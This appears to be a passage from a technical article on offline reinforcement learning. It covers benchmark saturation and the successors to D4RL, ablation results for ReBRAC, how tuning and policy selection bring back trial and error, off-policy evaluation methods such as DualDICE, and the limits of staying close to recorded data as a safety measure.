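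The other changes have little to do with the penalties. ReBRAC's networks have three hidden layers instead of two. The critic uses layer normalization, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard range. Other researchers had found that this prevents extreme estimates for unfamiliar actions. On Gym-MuJoCo, each training update uses 1,024 recorded steps instead of the typical 256. On AntMaze, the discount factor rises from 0.99 to 0.999. The longest route in D4RL's AntMaze is about 400 steps, according to Park and colleagues. A reward that far away keeps about 2% of its value at a discount of 0.99 and about 67% at 0.999.

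ReBRAC averaged 81.2 on 18 Gym-MuJoCo datasets and 76.8 on the six AntMaze datasets. It scored 107.0 on hopper-medium-expert, where BRAC had scored 0.8. It scored 60.4 and 54.4 on the two large AntMaze tasks, with wide variation between runs. Its 82.5 on walker2d-medium was barely above BRAC's score, which was already good.

Tarasov and colleagues then removed one feature at a time and averaged the results over four new runs:

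| Version | Gym-MuJoCo | AntMaze | Adroit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ReBRAC | 80.6 | 75.3 | 58.0 |
| No actor penalty | 22.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| No critic penalty | 81.1 | 72.2 | 56.9 |
| Same weight for both penalties | 79.8 | 76.9 | 56.7 |
| No layer normalization | 59.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 |
| One hidden layer fewer | 78.5 | 18.1 | 59.0 |

Returning to the usual discount factor cut the AntMaze average to 21.0. Without the actor's penalty, ReBRAC failed on most tasks, so it still needed to keep the policy close to the data. ReBRAC's main change to the penalties was to give them separate weights, but this contributed almost nothing. ReBRAC did about as well with a single weight, which gives it the structure of BRAC's value penalty, or with no critic penalty, which gives it the structure of policy regularization. BRAC's older idea could therefore solve most of AntMaze with a suitable network and discount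 factor.

No single improvement to TD3+BC was enough, though. Adding only layer normalization gave an average AntMaze score of 35.6, and adding only a hidden layer gave 44.1.

The 2020 and 2023 scores are not strictly comparable. D4RL's maintainers had since released new versions of the locomotion datasets, which fixed a problem with the Hopper data. The Gym-MuJoCo average for ReBRAC also includes kinds of data missing from the first table. Tarasov and colleagues chose the penalty weights for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator, then ran the chosen settings with ten new random seeds. But tuning the weights can't explain the whole difference on AntMaze. They estimated that a random choice from the weights they searched would average 67.9 there, while BRAC's six scores in 2020 average 23.3.

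### Saturation and harder successors

Tarasov and colleagues wrote in 2023 that scores on D4RL's Gym-MuJoCo tasks had saturated, with no notable progress for some time. ReBRAC and a competing method both scored above 100 on one of these tasks, hopper-medium-expert, which leaves a better algorithm little room to show its advantage. Other parts of D4RL remain hard. ReBRAC scored at most 0.2 when given 25 human demonstrations of opening a door, hammering a nail or moving a ball.

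Rafailov and colleagues also considered D4RL's robots unrealistic and objected that much of its locomotion data still came from reinforcement learning runs. Their benchmark, D5RL, simulates commercially available robots, often gives the agent camera images, and includes about 20 hours of new recordings of people operating a robotic arm. Two of its kitchen tasks reuse D4RL's demonstrations but replace the exact positions of objects with images. CQL, which had scored about 50 on D4RL's versions, scored zero on these, and none of the reinforcement learning methods beat cloning. However, IQL (implicit Q-learning), which avoids evaluating unrecorded actions, scored 0.93 on a running task for a four-legged robot, compared with 0.68 for cloning.

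OGBench, from Park and colleagues, has 85 datasets and much longer tasks than D4RL. It keeps the layouts of D4RL's medium and large mazes and adds a "giant" maze twice the size of the large one. It also adds a humanoid robot that may need 3,000 steps to reach its goal. The original tasks give the agent a different goal in each test, but other versions have a fixed goal and ordinary rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses 50 of these fixed-goal versions as its standard tests.

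Mu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserve Support, Not Correspondence*, compare ReBRAC with newer methods on both benchmarks. The scores are average success rates in percent:

| Tasks | ReBRAC | Best method compared |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL AntMaze | 78 | 84 |
| OGBench AntMaze, large | 81 | 90 |
| OGBench AntMaze, giant | 26 | 45 |
| OGBench humanoid, medium maze | 22 | 68 |
| OGBench humanoid, large maze | 2 | 11 |
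| OGBench AntSoccer (dribbling a ball) | 0 | 69 |

ReBRAC does about as well on OGBench's large AntMaze as on D4RL's mazes, but its success rate drops sharply when the route is longer or the simulated robot is harder to control. On the giant maze, it still scores higher than every other method except Mu and colleagues' own, which scored 45 after they tuned it for that maze but 3 with its default setting.

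These OGBench tests use long recordings of a noisy expert walking between random goals. Park and colleagues also provide "stitch" datasets, whose recordings each cover at most four cells of the maze, so the agent may have to join up to eight recordings to reach a goal. The best goal-reaching method they tested succeeded 65% of the time on the giant AntMaze with the long recordings and 2% with the short ones. A high score on a maze is therefore weak evidence of stitching unless the recordings are short enough to require it.

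### D4RL's datasets today

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, report that no one actively maintains the original D4RL code anymore. Its datasets are now available in Minari, an open-source library from the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains reinforcement learning software. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, still call D4RL the default benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. In November 2026 the library held 338 datasets, including 31 in its D4RL collection, which covers the mazes, the robotic hand and the kitchen, but not Flow or CARLA. Minari's locomotion datasets are new and use stronger experts, so a score of 100 represents a higher reward there than in D4RL.

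Younis and colleagues regenerated the D4RL data using the original procedures, but the simulators had changed and the results are not identical. On the new large AntMaze datasets, behavior cloning scored 20.0 and 16.0, where it had scored zero in 2020. CQL's score on the expert hammering data fell from 86.7 to 0.3. Part of the difference arises because Younis and colleagues report the best policy from each training run rather than the last, but this can only raise scores, so it can't explain CQL's fall.

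## Does training on recorded data remove the risks of trial and error?

A policy can do harm during training, while its developer chooses among trained policies, and after deployment. Offline reinforcement learning removes exploration from training, so no half-trained driving policy takes wrong turns in real traffic. But developers usually choose among trained policies by letting each one act, which brings back trial and error.

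### Choosing a policy by trying it out

Wu and colleagues chose BRAC's settings this way. Their grid search produced 150 trained policies for each variant and robot. If they tested every policy for 200 episodes, the number used for each published score, the search for one variant on one robot took 30,000 episodes. Running them in a simulator requires only computing time, but if the policies were driving cars on real roads, most of the trips would use a policy worse than the one finally chosen.

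Wu and colleagues also tested whether a developer could choose a policy without running it, by checking whether policies with higher learned Q-values performed better. They found that the Q-values were "not a good indicator", even when they stayed within a reasonable range. At the commuter's junction, a developer who picked the policy with the highest estimated value would get the worst one. The critic overrates the side street, so its estimate of the policy's value falls from 14.00 to 10.06 as the penalty weight α rises from 0.3 to 10, while the driver's actual average rises from 5.00 to 9.93.

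D4RL has a rule against tuning on the final test. Fu and colleagues warned that extensive tuning in the simulator leads to overly optimistic expectations, because developers of real systems can't do the same. They therefore set aside some tasks for tuning and others for measuring final performance. For the robotic hand, researchers tune on twirling a pen and opening a door, then test on hammering a nail and moving a ball. For the walking robots, they tune on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and test on Hopper and Ant. Each maze has a separate version for the final test. A company could similarly tune in a simulator and use the same settings on the real system.

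This works only if good settings carry over from one task to another. Omi and colleagues later found default settings that transferred well across datasets. They also found that most algorithms depend mainly on one to three settings, though which ones often differs between datasets. Many researchers kept tuning on the tasks they reported results on, as Tarasov and colleagues did with ReBRAC.

### Four kinds of offline reinforcement learning

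Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, distinguish four settings that researchers often treat as one:

| Setting | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Train one policy without any interaction | No changes |
| Selection before deployment | Train several policies and choose one using a limited number of test episodes | No changes |
| Selection after deployment | Train several policies and deploy one | Switch between policies according to their results |
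| Offline-to-online | Train one policy, perhaps with limited interaction | Continue training it on new experience |

Only the zero-shot setting avoids trial and error completely. Jackson and colleagues found that many papers report scores after extensive tuning in the test environment, which implicitly involves selecting policies before deployment. Researchers rarely say how many test episodes they used, so a higher score may reflect more tuning rather than a better algorithm.

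Jackson and colleagues make that budget visible by counting the test episodes. For each algorithm, they train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from a fixed range and record each policy's scores over many episodes. To simulate a developer's choice, they draw eight of the 20 and use a bandit, a rule for dividing trials among uncertain options, to divide the test episodes among them. The bandit tests the policy with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its average score so far plus a bonus that shrinks with repeated testing. At each budget, the researchers select the policy with the best estimate and look up its true average. They repeat the simulation 500 times. The range of settings must stay the same for every dataset, because otherwise researchers would effectively be using a different method for each task.

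They compared ten existing algorithms on nine D4RL datasets, and none did well on all of them. ReBRAC had the top score at one or more budgets on five datasets, and IQL did on four. Three methods that learn a model of the environment never beat behavior cloning outside the locomotion tasks, at any budget. Their developers originally tested them only on locomotion.

More testing sometimes led to a worse choice. Suppose one policy always scores 80, while another scores 100 on half its runs and 40 on the rest, for an average of 70. After one test of each, the worse policy has the higher score half the time. Among the policies that ReBRAC produced on hopper-medium, Jackson and colleagues found a group of similar "distractor" policies, which had lower averages than the best policies but higher maximum scores. As the bandit tested each policy for the first time, it became more likely to select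 a distractor.

### How much tuning changes the ranking

Omi and colleagues studied tuning on a much larger scale in September 2026. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. No algorithm dominated. ACT, which copies short sequences of recorded actions and ignores rewards, did best overall on continuous control. IQL did best on data from policies trained by reinforcement learning. On Atari games, behavior cloning restricted to the better recorded trajectories did best.

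Tuning also changed how the methods ranked. Omi and colleagues compared their tuned policies on 49 datasets with versions that followed the original code and published settings as closely as possible. BCQ ranked above IQL with the published settings but below it after tuning. In 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, scores varied more between settings than between random seeds, so running more seeds with the same settings does not measure the larger source of uncertainty.

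The choice of datasets also affected which algorithm performed best. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of ten continuous-control datasets, about a quarter of the sets had a different winner from the full collection of 57. With sets of 20, 15% still did. Rankings also transferred poorly between data from humans, scripted controllers and trained policies, so an algorithm that a developer picks for its results on simulated experts may do worse on human data.

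This amount of tuning is possible only where mistakes are harmless. Omi and colleagues tested each policy over 100 episodes, for a total of about 16 million. In continuous control, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 settings. Even that smaller search takes 2,500 to 5,000 test episodes for one algorithm on one dataset.

### Estimating performance without acting

Off-policy evaluation offers a way to choose without these tests, because it needs only recorded data. The simplest method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded trips that the new policy would have been more likely to take. Each trip's total reward is multiplied by

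π(a₀|s₀)/π_b(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁) × …

with one ratio for every action. Suppose a new policy always takes the side street at the junction, as 1% of the recorded drivers did. The ten trips down the side street each get a weight of 100, and the other 990 get a weight of 0. If those ten drivers happened to meet green lights, the estimate will be too high.

Long trips make this much worse because the ratios multiply. If each of a hundred recorded actions is 10% more likely under the new policy than under the behavior policy, the trip gets a weight of about 13,800. If each is 10% less likely, the weight is about 0.00003. A few trips can then determine the whole estimate, a problem researchers call the curse of horizon.

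Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, avoid multiplying the ratios. They weight each recorded step by how often the new policy would reach that state and take that action, compared with how often the pair occurs in the data:

w(s, a) = d^π(s, a) / d^D(s, a)

Here d^π is the new policy's distribution over states and actions, with later steps discounted, and d^D is the distribution in the data. The average of w(s, a) · r over the data gives the policy's value per step. The difficulty is that d^π is unknown, because the new policy has never acted. DualDICE finds the weights by choosing a function ν that minimizes

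½ · E_D[(ν(s, a) − γ · E[ν(s′, a′)])²] − (1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀, a₀)]

Neither the first average nor the last requires the new policy to act in the environment. The first covers the recorded steps, with a′ drawn from the new policy, and the last covers starting states s₀ and the actions a₀ that the new policy would take there.

This works because the ν terms from successive steps cancel when x(s, a), the expression inside the square, is averaged over the steps that the new policy would take. Only the starting term remains, (1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀, a₀)]. The problem is therefore to minimize ½ · d^D · x² − d^π · x for each state and action. The minimum is at x = d^π/d^D, which is the weight w. In practice, one neural network learns ν and another learns the weights.

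DualDICE doesn't require the behavior policy's probabilities, so it can use data from several unknown sources. However, the data must contain every state and action that the policy being evaluated would reach. Nachum and colleagues obtained good estimates on two simulated control tasks, Cartpole and Reacher, where an earlier ratio-based method was unstable. The estimates became more accurate as the behavior policy came closer to the policy being evaluated.

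### How reliable the estimates are

Nachum later helped build a benchmark for such methods. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) took datasets from D4RL and RL Unplugged and supplied 10 to 96 policies for each task. They measured each policy's true value by running it for at least 1,000 episodes. They then compared six types of evaluation method by the size of their errors, how well they ranked the policies, and how far their top-ranked policy fell short of the best one.

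No method came close to perfect on any of these measures. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was 0.69 on RL Unplugged and 0.25 on D4RL, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The RL Unplugged data covered many situations, and the policies had learned from those data. The D4RL policies had learned online, so they were less likely to resemble the D4RL data.

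Fitted Q-evaluation, one of the better methods, trains a critic for the policy under evaluation. It uses the same kind of targets as ordinary Q-learning and can fail in a similar way. On some tasks, one version severely overestimated poor policies, which is the most dangerous mistake when choosing what to deploy. A later relative of DualDICE was among the weaker methods on RL Unplugged. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues suspected that this was due to the relationship between the data and the policies, since in their experience all methods work better when the behavior policy is a noisy version of the policy under evaluation.

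Recorded data can rank policies much more accurately when they stay close to that data. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) found rank correlations between estimated and actual performance above 0.9 on most tasks for behavior cloning and for another method that keeps the policy near the data. For D4PG, which lacks this restriction, the correlation was quite low on the hardest locomotion tasks. Behavior regularization of the kind BRAC uses may therefore help with choosing a policy as well as training one. However, the policies that depart furthest from the data are the hardest to evaluate from it, even though they most need checking.

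Ranking policies does not show that any of them is safe. Wu and colleagues had hoped that off-policy evaluation would be easier for choosing settings, which requires only a ranking. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini point out in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that deployment may still require an absolute estimate, to judge its cost and danger. For example, the best of eight driving policies may be worse than the human drivers it would replace.

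Research on these estimates continues, mostly in simulators. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) uses the 2021 benchmark and describes the state of the art on it as a method based on learned models of the environment. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) tests its estimates on D4RL tasks with 768-step trajectories.

### Allowing a few deployments

If some interaction is unavoidable, developers can limit how often they deploy a new policy. *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020), a collaboration with Nachum, counts how many different policies collect data during learning. Online soft actor-critic uses between 100,000 and a million on common benchmarks because it changes the policy after every step. The paper's method learned to control the same simulated robots with five to ten policies.

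Matsushima and colleagues' method, BREMEN, collects 100,000 or 200,000 steps with one policy and then trains offline. It learns several models of the environment and clones the policy that collected the latest batch. It then improves this clone on simulated experience in small steps, each with a limit on KL divergence. This keeps the policy near the data without a penalty like BRAC's, and in their experiments it worked better than an explicit KL penalty. When they applied BRAC and BCQ repeatedly under the same limits on data collection, both often struggled to make any progress.

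Matsushima and colleagues consider it necessary to validate each policy before use, so fewer deployments mean fewer policies to check. But deploying fewer policies may not reduce the number of harmful actions. BREMEN's first policy acts at random for at least 100,000 steps, which would be unacceptable in a car or a hospital. BREMEN also needed considerably more steps than online soft actor-critic to reach the same performance. It could start from existing records instead of random actions, and Matsushima and colleagues also tested it on fixed datasets.

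### What closeness to the data can guarantee

A policy that stays close to its data avoids many actions whose consequences nobody has observed. This makes it safer only if the recorded behavior was safe. Suppose recorded drivers run a red light at 1% of junctions, and the critic assigns running the light a value 1 higher than stopping because it saves time. With BRAC's KL penalty and α = 1, the best policy runs the light 2.7% of the time, nearly three times as often as the recorded drivers, even though its divergence from the data is only about 0.01.

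Average reward can also hide rare harm. A policy that earns 10.5 on 999 trips out of 1,000 but crashes on the other, for a reward of −100, averages 10.39. It would rank above a policy that earns 10 on every trip. A test of 100 trips would include no crash about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that crashes occur on fewer than one trip in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 trips without one. A large enough penalty for crashes would change the ranking, but only if the tests or the records contained crashes.

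Staying close to the data can make up for a badly specified reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that offline methods can behave well on D4RL tasks even when trained on wrong rewards. It attributes this to the combination of biases in the data and cautious algorithms, which learn to stay in situations that the data covers. For example, if the recordings of a hopping robot end whenever it falls, a cautious algorithm learns to keep the robot upright.

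If every reward in the dataset were zero, a policy trained with BRAC's value penalty could do no better than copy the behavior policy exactly, which would reduce its penalty to zero. On expert data, this copy would score close to 100 without having learned anything from rewards.

This helps safety in fields where correct rewards are hard to specify, provided that the data contain good behavior. But staying within the data can also prevent a correct reward from having its intended effect. If every recorded driver speeds, the policy will speed too, however heavily the reward penalizes speeding.

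The finding also weakens D4RL as a test of learning from rewards, because a method may score well mainly by staying near good data. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends training each method on wrong rewards as well as the true ones. A high score with wrong rewards would indicate that much of the method's success comes from the data rather than the rewards. Behavior cloning, which ignores rewards, is a rougher check. In D4RL's original results, it outscored every reinforcement learning method on hopper-medium-expert.
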